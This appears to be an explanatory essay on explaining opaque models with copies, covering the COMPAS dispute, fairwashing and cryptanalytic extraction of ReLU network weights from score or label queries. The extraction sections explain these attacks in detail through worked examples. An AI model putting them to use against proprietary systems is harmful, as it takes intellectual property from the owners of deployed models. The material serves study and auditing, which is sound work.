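The number of inputs was also disputed. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant complained that researchers described COMPAS as a risk model with 137 inputs. It said most of those questionnaire items assess a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues agree that the violent score uses at most 26 of the items.

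CUNY's teaching case *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* lists a further defence that equivant published in 2024, and Rodà (2025) re-examines both sides' evidence and arguments. Rudin and colleagues said in 2020 that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent. They acknowledge that, without the formula, only the model's designers can verify the reconstruction.

### Rudin's objection to explaining with copies

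In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against relying on a separate model to explain an opaque one when the decisions are serious. She writes that an explanation that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it is wrong for one person in ten, no individual can know whether to trust it.

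This argument is strongest for targets that are too complicated to understand, because a readable copy has to leave something out. But Rudin also counts a simple model as a black box if it is secret. Such a model can be copied perfectly, and the copy is useful because the owner won't reveal the original. The Amazon model that Tramèr and colleagues copied with 650 queries is an example.

When a copy isn't perfect, the investigator can limit the claim to regions where the copy has passed a test. Suppose a copy of a lending model agrees with its target on 99% of applicants over 25 but only 70% of younger ones. The investigator can report the rule for applicants over 25 and say that the rule for younger ones is unknown. The investigator has to define the region by the inputs and test the copy on fresh points, since anyone can get perfect agreement by leaving out the errors afterwards. This limits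 false claims but doesn't explain why the lender refused a loan to a 22-year-old.

Rudin also argues that a copy can use different features from the original model. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because these features are correlated with race, a copy could predict the scores fairly well with the rule "high risk if Black". That rule would summarize the scores but misrepresent how the model produces them. She thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, and she suggests calling such copies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

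Queries can often resolve this ambiguity. If the target accepts race as an input, the investigator can change only race and see whether the answer changes. In Rudin's example, this would change the copy's answer but not the target's. Two models that agree on every possible input must depend on race in the same way. Nobody outside the company could run this test on COMPAS, so Rudin's objection holds there, and "summary of predictions" is an accurate name for a copy trained on the public records.

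Such a summary can still be useful. Tan and colleagues deliberately included race and gender as inputs to their copies, even though the target might not use them. They point out that removing race from a model's inputs doesn't remove bias, because the model can learn the same pattern from correlated features such as income. A copy that includes race can reveal that pattern, but it doesn't show that the target uses race as an input.

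Rudin proposes replacing opaque models with readable ones. She reports that a three-part rule predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. The rule predicts arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. This is a good argument against buying an opaque model, but an investigator can't use it to find out what a model already in use is doing.

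### Fairwashing

A company could also choose a misleading copy on purpose. *Fairwashing* means presenting an unfair model as fair by manipulating its explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that mostly lends to one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that belonging to that group would have secured it too.

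A faithful copy can hide such a rule. Suppose a bank receives 500 applications from group A and 500 from group B, and decides by group alone, approving everyone in A and nobody in B. In group A, 450 applicants have high incomes, compared with 50 in group B. The bank publishes a copy with the rule "approve if income is high", which doesn't use group at all. This copy is wrong about the 50 applicants in A with low incomes and the 50 in B with high incomes, so its fidelity is 90%, overall and within each group.

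The copy's errors show that the bank treats the two groups differently. Every error in group A is an applicant whom the bank approves but the copy refuses, and every error in group B is the reverse. Among high-income applicants in group B, the copy's fidelity is zero. An auditor should therefore ask for the fidelity and the direction of the errors for each combination of group and income.

*Fairwashing* (2019) introduced LaundryML, an algorithm that automates the search for such copies. It searches many *rule lists* (sequences of if-then rules) for ones that match the target closely and also satisfy a fairness constraint. Experiments on real datasets showed that the search is feasible.

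Testing the copy on new people may not reveal that it follows a different rule. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that these copies can also rationalise a target's later decisions about people outside the group they were built to explain, and can transfer to other targets. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that detection will be difficult in practice, and propose measuring the risk by computing the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity copies.

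In the bank example, this range is narrow if unfairness means the gap between the groups' approval rates. The bank's gap is 100 percentage points. A copy with at least 90% fidelity makes at most 100 errors, and each error changes the gap by 0.2 points, so the copy's gap must be at least 80 points. The published copy's gap is exactly 80 points. At this level of fidelity, the bank can't hide most of the gap, but it can still hide the cause.

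The protection disappears when one group is small. If group B made up 5% of applicants, a copy could be wrong about all of them and still have a fidelity of 95%. An auditor who can query the bank's model can expose the rule by changing a rich applicant's group from B to A while keeping income the same. Applicants who receive only an explanation can't run this test. The test wouldn't detect a bank's use of postcode as a substitute for group, so the auditor should also compare the groups' approval rates.

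### Which claims carry over to the target

What an investigator can say about the target depends on the kind of claim:

| Claim about the target | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It approves about 40% of applicants | The copy's approval rate, with a margin equal to the disagreement rate on the same kind of applicants |
| Its boundary follows this line in this region | High fidelity on fresh points from the region, including points close to both sides of the line |
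| It uses this feature | Two queries that differ only in the feature and get different answers |
| It rarely or never uses this feature | Many such pairs with no change |
| It computes its answers in the same way as the copy | Evidence from inside the target |
| It has learned the labelling rule | True labels, as well as the target's answers |

Showing that a feature matters takes less evidence than showing that it doesn't. If the target gives consistent answers, one pair of inputs that differ only in that feature but get different classes proves that the feature matters. If 300 random pairs show no change in class, the investigator can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that changing the feature in that way affects the class of fewer than about 1% of inputs. When the target returns scores, comparing them is more informative, because a feature can affect the score without changing the class.

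With a fixed table of records, the investigator can't create these pairs and has to look for them in the table. Two people who match on every recorded feature except one may also differ on an unrecorded feature. A claim about a single feature therefore needs extra assumptions, such as the ones Rudin and colleagues made about the lower edge, and the investigator should state them with the result.

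## Recovering the target's own weights

A trained copy only approximates the target, so the investigator has to test which claims about the copy also hold for the target. If the target is a ReLU network, the investigator can sometimes recover its own weights, up to changes that do not affect its answers. The network's score bends wherever a hidden unit switches on or off, and these bends reveal the unit's weights. Much of this work comes from cryptography. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argue that recovering weights from chosen queries is much like recovering a cipher's secret key from chosen messages.

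### Finding a unit from a kink

Take the target

f(x) = 3 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5

and suppose that it returns this score exactly. The investigator knows only that it has two inputs and one hidden layer of ReLU units.

1. Choose a line through input space, here x₂ = 0, and measure the slope of the score at several points, using two close queries each time. The slope is 0 at x₁ = −1, −1 at x₁ = 0.5 and 2 at x₁ = 2.
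2. Find the kinks. The score is straight between them, so the straight pieces on either side of a kink meet there. The pieces 0.5 and 0.5 − x₁ meet at x₁ = 0, and the pieces 0.5 − x₁ and 2x₁ − 2.5 meet at x₁ = 1.
3. Measure the full gradient on each side of each kink by changing one input at a time.
4. Subtract the gradient on the left from the gradient on the right.

| Kink | Gradient on the left | Gradient on the right | Jump |
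|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (2, 7) | (3, 6) |

Only one unit switches at each kink, so the jump is that unit's weights times its output weight, up to sign. The jump (3, 6) is 3 × (1, 2), so the unit's weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. Its boundary passes through the kink at (1, 0), which makes the bias −1 if the weights are (1, 2). The boundary is therefore x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. Similarly, the jump (−1, 1) at the origin gives the boundary x₁ = x₂.

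Extending the straight pieces until they meet can suggest a kink that isn't there. The two outer pieces, 0.5 and 2x₁ − 2.5, meet at x₁ = 1.5. The target returns 0.5 there, but its slope is 2 on both sides. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by repeatedly halving any interval whose ends have different slopes until they locate the kink.

Halving can still miss units, because an interval may contain several kinks and have the same slope at both ends. For example, the function ReLU(x₁) − 2 ReLU(x₁ − 0.01) + ReLU(x₁ − 0.02) is tent-shaped, with slope zero everywhere outside an interval of width 0.02. With more inputs, a network's output can vary only inside a small box that almost no line crosses. Jagielski and colleagues use this construction to prove that some networks are impractical to extract even with score access. Extracting their two-layer networks of width 3k takes on the order of pᵏ queries,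 where p measures the precision of the numbers.

### Settling the signs

A kink shows where a unit switches but not on which side it is active. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021) points out that reversing the signs of a unit's weights and bias leaves its kinks in the same places. The unit that switches at (1, 0) could be ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) or ReLU(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 1). The output weight is 3 in both cases, because the slope rises by the same amount.

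Carlini and colleagues settle the sign by starting at the kink and moving so that only this unit's input changes. Moving from (1, 0) along the direction (1, 1) keeps x₁ − x₂ fixed, so the other unit's output stays the same. The score is −0.5 at both (1, 0) and (0.9, −0.1), but 0.4 at (1.1, 0.1). The unit must be inactive on the side where the score doesn't change, so it is active where x₁ + 2x₂ is above 1. For the other unit, the investigator moves from the origin along the direction (2, −1), which keeps x₁ + 2x₂ fixed. The score stays at 0.5 at (−0.2, 0.1) but falls to 0.2 at (0.2, −0.1), so that unit is active where x₁ is larger than x₂.

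A single gradient can also determine both signs. To the left of both kinks, the four possible combinations of signs would give gradients of (0, 0), (−3, −6), (1, −1) and (−2, −7). The target's gradient there is (0, 0), so both units are inactive. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) uses measured gradients in a similar way to solve for all the signs in a layer at once. A layer with more units than inputs may not leave enough freedom for either test to tell the units apart.

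The final bias is 0.5, the score where both units are inactive. The investigator now has a formula that equals the target's score on the whole plane, including points far from any query.

### What no query can recover

The order of the units and the scale of each remain unknown, since neither affects the network's output. Canales-Martínez and colleagues add that no query can distinguish two units with identical weights and biases from a single merged unit, or detect a unit whose output the next layer multiplies by zero.

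A unit that never switches within the domain has no kink there, but if it is always on, it still adds a linear term. Suppose the target also contained ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 10), and the investigator could query only inputs between −2 and 2. The gradient on the far left would then be (1, 1), which none of the four combinations produces. The investigator could match every answer in the domain by adding x₁ + x₂ + 10 to the copy, but couldn't tell from the answers whether one unit or several had produced that term.

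Queries can leave more about the weights undetermined when a network has several layers. Rolnick and Körding (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, consider a unit that is active only when a certain unit in the next layer is inactive. Slightly changing the weight between them doesn't affect any answer, so queries can't determine that weight exactly. They show that such networks are not isolated special cases.

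### Why depth makes it harder

If the target has several hidden layers, the investigator recovers the first layer, uses it to compute what the second layer receives, and then treats the second layer as if it were the first. Researchers call this peeling. Each step is harder than it is in a network with one hidden layer.

The kinks of all layers appear mixed together along any line. A first-layer unit switches along a complete hyperplane, but a deeper unit's boundary bends. Rolnick and Körding prove that, apart from exceptional cases, it bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. An investigator can therefore look for first-layer kinks by testing whether the hyperplane continues far from the kink. Carlini and colleagues instead calculate weights at every kink as if it belonged to the first layer. Kinks of the same first-layer unit give the same direction, while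 those of deeper units give directions that look unrelated.

Measuring a second-layer unit's weights also requires controlling the first layer's outputs, which the investigator can do only indirectly. At a typical input, about half of the first-layer units output zero, so the second-layer unit's weights on those outputs have no visible effect. Carlini and colleagues calculate the visible weights at several kinks of the same unit and join the partial lists where they overlap.

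Small errors grow from layer to layer. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can be enough to prevent recovery of the third layer. They added a step that refines the weights already found before moving to the next layer. Their test for a single unit's sign works only if the layers are narrow enough for the investigator to change that unit's input alone. Otherwise they tried every combination of signs, of which there are 2ⁿ for a layer of n units.

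### Results with score access

Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of two-, three- and four-layer networks, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Their method doesn't require the number of units in advance, but it sometimes failed to identify a small fraction of the second-layer weights. They expect the number of queries for the first layer to grow roughly with the number of inputs times the total number of units.

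Carlini and colleagues recovered whole networks and compared their query counts with those of earlier methods:

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries, earlier method | Queries, Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 32 | 25,120 | 301,000 (Jagielski and colleagues) | 602,000 |
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 1.2 million (Jagielski and colleagues) | 3.0 million |
| 10 | 10, 10 | 210 | 4.2 million (Rolnick and Körding) | 66,000 |
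| 10 | 20, 20 | 420 | Failed after ten attempts (Rolnick and Körding) | 140,000 |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | None | 228,000 |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | None | 371,000 |

For the networks with one hidden layer, the method of Jagielski and colleagues used fewer queries than the newer method of Carlini and colleagues but was far less precise. On the 32-unit network, its copy's score could be wrong by as much as 23, compared with less than a hundred-millionth for the newer method. Carlini and colleagues copied the network with 100,480 weights in under an hour.

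Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the need to try every combination of signs. Their main technique, the *neuron wiggle*, starts at a kink and changes the input slightly in a direction that moves one unit's input much more than the others'. The change passes through that unit to the score only if the unit is active, so comparing the effects of moving in both directions gives an estimate of the sign. A single estimate can be wrong, so they combined estimates from 200 points per unit. The running time of the whole attack became *polynomial*, meaning it grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of multiplying with each added unit.

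They demonstrated it on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 units. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, whereas trying every combination would have required testing up to 2²⁵⁶ possibilities per layer. But the experiment recovered only the signs, not the full set of 1.2 million weights. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work by Liu and colleagues extended practical extraction from three hidden layers to eight.

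Most of these attacks require the investigator to know the number of layers and units. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how to find these numbers too. They guess the number of units in a layer, starting from one, and run part of the extraction with each guess. If the guess is too large by three, for instance, the weight vectors calculated for the next layer end in three zeros.

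### What labels leave visible

With label-only access, the investigator can't detect a kink unless it lies on the decision boundary. On the line x₂ = 0, the example target has kinks at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, but its class changes elsewhere, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = 1.25.

Solving region by region shows that the target's negative class is a wedge between the lines x₁ − x₂ = 0.5 and 2x₁ + 7x₂ = 2.5, with its corner at (2/3, 1/6). The corner lies on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, where the first unit switches. The boundary never meets the second unit's line, x₁ = x₂, because the score on that line is at least 0.5.

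The corner gives one point on the first unit's line but not the line's direction. For example, the network

g(x) = ReLU(5x₁ + 13x₂ − 5.5) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5

returns the same class as the target on every input, although its first unit switches at a different line through the same corner. No number of label queries could tell the two apart.

More inputs make the problem easier because a bend is then more than a single point. With three inputs, the boundary bends along line segments, and two non-parallel segments from the same first-layer unit determine that unit's plane. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for three or more inputs. It also lists what labels cannot determine about the output layer. Multiplying all the class scores by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which is largest, so neither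 change affects the labels.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first method for recovering a ReLU network from labels, up to a constant factor in the score. The method's computing time grows as n × 2^(n² + n + k) for n units in k layers, so the exponent is 112 for ten units in two layers. Later papers describe the number of queries as polynomial, but Chen and colleagues' estimate of that number for deep networks includes a factor of 2ⁿ.

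In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, presented a method with polynomial cost. They note that the networks successfully extracted in 2024 had at most four hidden units. Their own method works as follows:

1. Find a point on the decision boundary by halving between two inputs of different classes.
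2. Walk along the boundary until its direction changes, which normally means that a unit has switched.
3. Group the bends that belong to the same unit, and calculate its weights up to sign.
4. Walk away from the bend in both directions until a unit in a later layer switches. The side with the shorter walk is more likely to be the active one.

Researchers reported extracting all 935,370 parameters of an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 units and a fourth of 64. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* notes that the implementation used information from inside the network, such as gradients, and did not count the time needed to group the bends. The experiment shows that the geometry contains enough information to recover the parameters, but an outsider with only query access could not have repeated it as run.

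### Is label-only extraction really polynomial?

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, October 2025) disputes the claim that the 2025 method is polynomial. The method needs several bends for every unit, and it is polynomial only if the investigator can find them with a polynomial number of queries. A unit that is almost always active rarely switches, so it produces very few bends. Ito and colleagues found such units in accurate trained networks, and the number of queries needed to see some of them switch grew exponentially with depth. If a unit never switches, no number of queries will reveal its weights directly.

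An always-active unit passes a linear function of the previous layer's outputs straight through to the next layer. Earlier researchers knew about these units but thought they mattered little. Carlini and colleagues considered them rare. Canales-Martínez and colleagues never encountered one in their trained networks, and argued that the next layer would absorb the unit's linear contribution. But Ito and colleagues show that leaving out even one can stop the attack. An investigator who doesn't know about a unit's contribution miscalculates what the next layer receives, and the error affects every layer after it.

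Their remedy, *cross-layer extraction*, relies on the same linearity. The input to a unit in the next layer is linear in the outputs of the recovered units and of the layer before them. Bends in the next layer, which are easier to find, can therefore reveal the missing contribution. The copy matches the target as long as the always-active units stay active, and Ito and colleagues argue that exceptions are exponentially rare.

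This seems a fair resolution, but it changes the claim. Polynomial complexity is plausible for making a copy that matches the target on nearly all inputs, but it has not been established for recovering every weight in a deep network. For some networks, recovering every weight is impossible.

Two other steps of the 2025 method also turned out to be slow. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, from August 2026, speeds up one of them, grouping the bends by unit. Its faster test of whether two bends belong to the same unit reduced the grouping time for 2,000 bends from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. Using labels alone, it recovered the weights of the first two layers, and of 26 of the 64 units in the third, of a digit classifier with four layers of 64 units. It did not recover the signs of these weights. The second layer took 1.8 billion queries and the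 third 4.9 billion.

Tang and colleagues examined the signs in September 2026 and found that, on a network with eight layers of 64 units, the walking method's individual votes were correct only 52% to 57% of the time. As a result, the method sometimes gave the wrong sign with high confidence. Even combined with a set of equations, it would have left 2⁵² combinations to try for this network and 2⁸² for a second one. Their alternative compares the direction of the decision boundary on the two sides of a bend, because a unit's own weights affect that direction only on the side where the unit is active. Combined with the same kind of equations, it recovered all 512 signs in the first network and all 320 in the second, using about 440 million queries for the second. However, they assumed that the earlier layers and the unsigned weights were already known.

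The best evidence for a complete attack also dates from September 2026. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) claim to be the first to extract trained deep networks using only labels from start to finish. Their targets classified digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The attack recovered every unit except those that were always or almost always inactive. The copies agreed with the targets on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs, but these were random draws from a normal distribution, not real images.

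Biswas and colleagues warned in October 2026 that high agreement doesn't prove the weights are right. When they stopped giving their sign search access to the target's weights, it made more mistakes, yet the final copies still agreed closely with the target. They had trained the copies' remaining parameters on the target's labels, and this training can compensate for errors in the recovered ones. On two targets trained on photographs, the copies agreed with the target only 56% and 58% of the time, even though other steps of the extraction had used information from inside the targets.

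### What extraction adds to an explanation

Rolnick and Körding report that training a copy to imitate a network by gradient descent completely fails to recover the network's weights, even when the copy has the same architecture. A trained copy may therefore agree with the target on every test point while dividing the input space along different boundaries. If extraction succeeds in recovering the weights, the copy has the same boundaries as the target.

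Recovering the weights can distinguish rules that fit the same recorded answers, such as the difference and sum rules for XOR, which agree on the four corners. If the target is one of the two networks from earlier and returns its score, the investigator can tell which by querying it along the line x₂ = 0.3. The difference network has a single kink at x₁ = 0.3, while the sum network has kinks at −0.3 and 0.7. The investigator doesn't need to guess in advance where the rules disagree, and the recovered formula also covers small regions that a fidelity test could miss.

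Extraction needs much stronger assumptions than training a copy:

- **The target is a ReLU network, or something similar.** Sigmoid units have no kinks, so the method doesn't work on them. Most of the attacks also assume fully connected layers.
- **The investigator can query any input.** Many useful queries are unlike real data, and a service may reject them.
- **The answers are consistent and, for score access, very precise.** Carlini and colleagues assumed 64-bit arithmetic in 2020. If a service rounds its score to two decimals, a slope measured over a step of 0.01 can be wrong by 1, which is as large as one of the jumps in the example. Rolnick and Körding say that adding noise to the answers defeats their method.

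Kinks alone can't prove the first assumption. A program with no hidden units could return the same scores as the example target along the line x₂ = 0 by storing three linear formulas and choosing between them. If the investigator knows that the target is a ReLU network of the right form, extraction is evidence about how the target computes its answers. Otherwise, extraction only gives a formula for those answers.

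It is also hard to prove that an extraction has succeeded. Jagielski and colleagues show that checking whether two networks agree on every binary input is NP-hard, even for someone who has both sets of weights. An investigator who can only query the target has to test the recovered copy on new inputs, just as they would test a trained copy.

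## Testing the rule that was read off

An investigator who has read a rule from a network can make two different claims. The first is that the target's answers follow the boundary given by the rule, and the second is that the network's hidden units compute its answers in a particular way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the same distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, even if its intermediate steps differ, and *explanatorily faithful* if those steps match too.

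An investigator can test the decision boundary with queries alone. To test the mechanism, they have to change units inside the network and check whether the effect matches the prediction. When the target is a black box, they can do this only to the copy, so the result applies only to the copy.

### Testing the boundary

Suppose the investigator has read the rule "positive when x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 0.5" from a copy on the unit square. They should write down the rule and its predictions before querying the target, so that they can't adjust the rule afterwards. Different inputs reveal different mistakes:

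| Test inputs | What they can reveal | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random points | Large regions with the wrong class | A boundary slightly out of place |
| Pairs on either side of the predicted boundary | A boundary slightly out of place | A separate region elsewhere |
| Points where a rival rule gives a different answer | Which of the two rules is wrong | Rules that nobody has considered |

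If the target's threshold is 0.52, the rule is wrong on only 2% of the square. Random points could easily miss the error, but one pair of points near the boundary is enough to reveal it. The two inputs differ by 0.49 at (0.8, 0.31) and by 0.51 at (0.8, 0.29), so the rule predicts negative for the first point and positive for the second, but the target returns negative for both.

The pairs should be spread along the whole predicted boundary. The test also needs points from the rest of the square, because any number of pairs along the boundary would miss a small positive disc around (0.5, 0.5), in the middle of the negative band.

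Rival rules can come from other copies, from simpler versions of the rule, or from versions that replace one feature with a correlated one.

### Testing the mechanism

Two networks can have the same boundary and compute it differently. Take these two, which both have two hidden units:

- Network A: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 0.5
- Network B: 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 1) − 1.5

On the unit square, x₂ − x₁ is at least −1, so B's second unit never switches off. Both networks' scores therefore equal |x₁ − x₂| − 0.5 throughout the square, and querying points there cannot distinguish the networks.

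Someone with access to the hidden units can test a hypothesis about one of them by replacing its output. For example, the hypothesis might be that the second unit responds only when x₂ is larger than x₁. The investigator runs the network on (0.4, 0) but replaces the second unit's output with its output at (0, 0). Since x₂ is not larger than x₁ in either input, the network's output should not change if the hypothesis is correct.

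| Network | Second unit at (0.4, 0) | Second unit at (0, 0) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The prediction is right for A and wrong for B, where the class changes. *Resampling*, or *patching*, means replacing a unit's output with its output on another input.

A cruder test is to set the unit's output to zero. Zero may be an unusual value for the unit, so the network can fail for reasons unrelated to what the unit detects. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on choosing the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected units to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units did almost nothing. Replacing the selected units' outputs with those from questions about other capitals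 also did almost nothing, because the outputs barely varied from one question to the next. The units supplied a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, much like a bias, so the drop from zeroing them is not good evidence that they store facts about capitals.

*Causal scrubbing* is a systematic form of resampling. For each unit, the investigator states which inputs are interchangeable under the hypothesis, then swaps the unit's outputs among those inputs, usually for many units at once. If the hypothesis is right, the network's answers should not change.

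### A hidden rule for images

Researchers who study the internal workings of networks usually choose their own problems, and they may choose ones that suit their methods. To avoid this, Stephen Casper of MIT posed two challenges in February 2023. He published the weights of two trained networks but kept their labelling rules secret. Contestants had to recover each rule from the network, as Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges, although Casper accepted the second solution with reservations.

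The first network sorted MNIST images, which are small pictures of handwritten digits, into two classes. Casper gave a few hints, including a picture of a "1". Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found the rule as follows:

1. They plotted the outputs of the 200 units in the last hidden layer along the two directions in which they varied most. The images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms.
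2. They generated the images that excited each unit most. Many of these looked like a "1" or like its inverse, with light and dark swapped.
3. They ran the network on the hint image and on its inverse. The hint lay at the far end of one arm, and its inverse matched the direction of the other.
4. They tried several measures of similarity until they found one that separated the classes.

The measure that worked was

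s(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ(cᵢ − 0.5)

Here cᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the hint, from 0 to 1, and xᵢ is its brightness in the image being classified, from 0 to 255. The image is in class 0 if s is between −17,305 and −7,762, and in class 1 otherwise. Clear matches to the "1" or to its inverse are therefore in class 1, and everything in between is in class 0. Since s is a weighted sum of the pixels, the boundary is a pair of parallel hyperplanes, as in the sum rule for XOR, but with 784 inputs and the classes reversed.

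Casper's own rule used a different formula. He had added up the absolute differences between the image's pixels and the hint's, and put images with a small or large total in class 1 and those with a medium total in class 0. The two rules are almost the same. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every pixel of the hint is fully black or white, then

|xᵢ − cᵢ| = cᵢ − 2xᵢ(cᵢ − 0.5)

Summed over the pixels, the distance equals a constant minus twice the similarity, so a band of distances corresponds to a band of similarities. This match is inexact because the hint contains grey pixels.

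The recovered rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. The network classified only 95.6% of test images correctly, so Casper's exact rule would have agreed with it on only 95.6% of those. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought the remaining disagreement was plausibly due to the network's errors. This is a good result if the goal is to find the labelling rule, but the recovered rule still mispredicts the network's output on 3.8% of images.

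A stricter test would use images close to the predicted boundary. For example, the rule puts an image with s = −8,000 in class 0. Brightening two black pixels to 255 where the hint is white raises s by 255 to −7,745, and the rule predicts that the class changes. If the network needs ten such pixels to change class, its boundary is not where the rule puts it.

### Changing the image network's units

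Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also hypothesized a mechanism in which 48 of the 200 units detect similarity to the "1", 31 detect similarity to its inverse, and the other 121 do nothing useful. The network returns class 1 if either group of detectors responds strongly enough, and class 0 otherwise.

The first test set the detectors to zero, which gave a misleading result. The inverse detectors have a negative baseline output when they find no match, so setting them to zero moved them towards "match found" and put almost every image in class 1. For example, suppose a unit outputs −3 without a match and 2 with one, and the score is the unit's output plus 1. Setting the unit to zero gives every image a score of 1, which puts it in the same class as a match.

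They then set each unit to its lowest output on any image in the dataset, which better represents "no match". For images closer to the inverse "1", removing the inverse detectors reduced performance to chance, about 50%, while removing the "1" detectors barely changed it. For images closer to the "1", the effects were reversed. The hypothesis had predicted both results.

For the final test, they used causal scrubbing on all 200 units together, replacing each unit's output with its output from another image. For useless units, the other image was chosen at random. For a detector that should have been inactive, they chose an image where it should also have been inactive. For one that should have been active, they chose an image with nearly the same similarity score. The network kept 93–94% of its original answers, as long as the scores of the swapped images differed by no more than about 1%.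 Scrambling every unit completely would have preserved only about half, because the classes are roughly equal in size. The hypothesis therefore explains most of the network's behaviour, but about 6% of the answers depend on differences that it treats as irrelevant.

Casper called this solution a clear win for the study of networks' internals. But he regretted giving the picture as a hint, because one person used it to find the labelling rule by playing with the model, without examining its mechanism. That person could have tested a claim about the boundary but had no evidence for a claim about the hidden units.

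### A hidden rule for pairs of numbers

The second network was a small *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. Its input was a pair of whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and its output was class 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs. It classified 98.6% of all pairs correctly and got about 180 wrong.

In a transformer, *attention* controls how much each part of the input contributes to later steps, and it can vary with the input. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced the attention with its average over all pairs, and the network still gave its original answer 92.9% of the time. In this simpler version, which they then analysed, x and y each add a fixed amount to two internal totals, and the network returns class 1 roughly when both totals are above their thresholds. Four lists, each with an entry for every possible number, reproduce about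 91.5% of the full network's answers.

They tested the last part of this explanation on the full network by causal scrubbing. They preserved only which side of its threshold each total was on, and dropped even that where it should not matter under the hypothesis. For instance, when one total was below its threshold, they swapped the other freely. The scrambled network was still right on about 94% of pairs.

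But Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could recover the labelling rule from this network, because the network hadn't learned it. The four lists looked like a compressed memory of the training pairs, which the network used to fill in the missing ones. Casper then revealed the rule:

1. Start with z = 0.
2. If x² is less than 200√y, add 3.
3. If y² is less than 600√x, subtract 2.
4. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5 and add the result to z.
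5. If y is less than 133 − x and z is less than −3, add 5.5.
6. Return class 0 if z is negative and class 1 otherwise.

Even a network with no errors could not have revealed this program exactly. Before step 5, z is always a whole number, so replacing 5.5 with 5.2 or 5.9 would not change any label. The network's function, by contrast, is completely known, because anyone can run it on all 12,769 pairs. A proposed boundary can therefore be checked at every pair, without sampling.

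Casper accepted the challenge as solved "with an asterisk". He took the result as evidence against the hope that networks generally contain readable programs, since this network seemed to label points by interpolating from nearby ones. He also wanted to know why the network made mistakes only near the curved parts of the boundary, when it had learned an irregular pattern of horizontal bars well.

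Another researcher later argued that the network does contain a coherent algorithm. For a fixed x, the class changes at most twice as y increases. For example, when x = 16, the rule gives class 0 for y = 0 and 1, class 1 from 2 to 48, and class 0 from 49 upwards. The researcher proposed that, for each x, the network learns one of six such patterns and the approximate values of y where the class changes. When all but four of the 1,024 units in one layer were set to zero, the network still reproduced 98.7% of its original answers.

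This account suggests an answer to Casper's question. The bars come from step 4, which depends only on x, so the network can store them as one entry for each x. It has to combine x and y accurately to place the curved boundaries. The network made no mistakes on rows without a switch and tended to make the most on rows with two.

In both explanations, contributions from x and y add up and then pass through thresholds, but the explanations differ on attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected its variations to be mostly noise. The other researcher averaged seven of the network's eight parallel attention *heads* and let one vary normally, which raised agreement with the full network from 92.9% to 97.1%. So the variation in that head matters, at least for about 4% of the answers.

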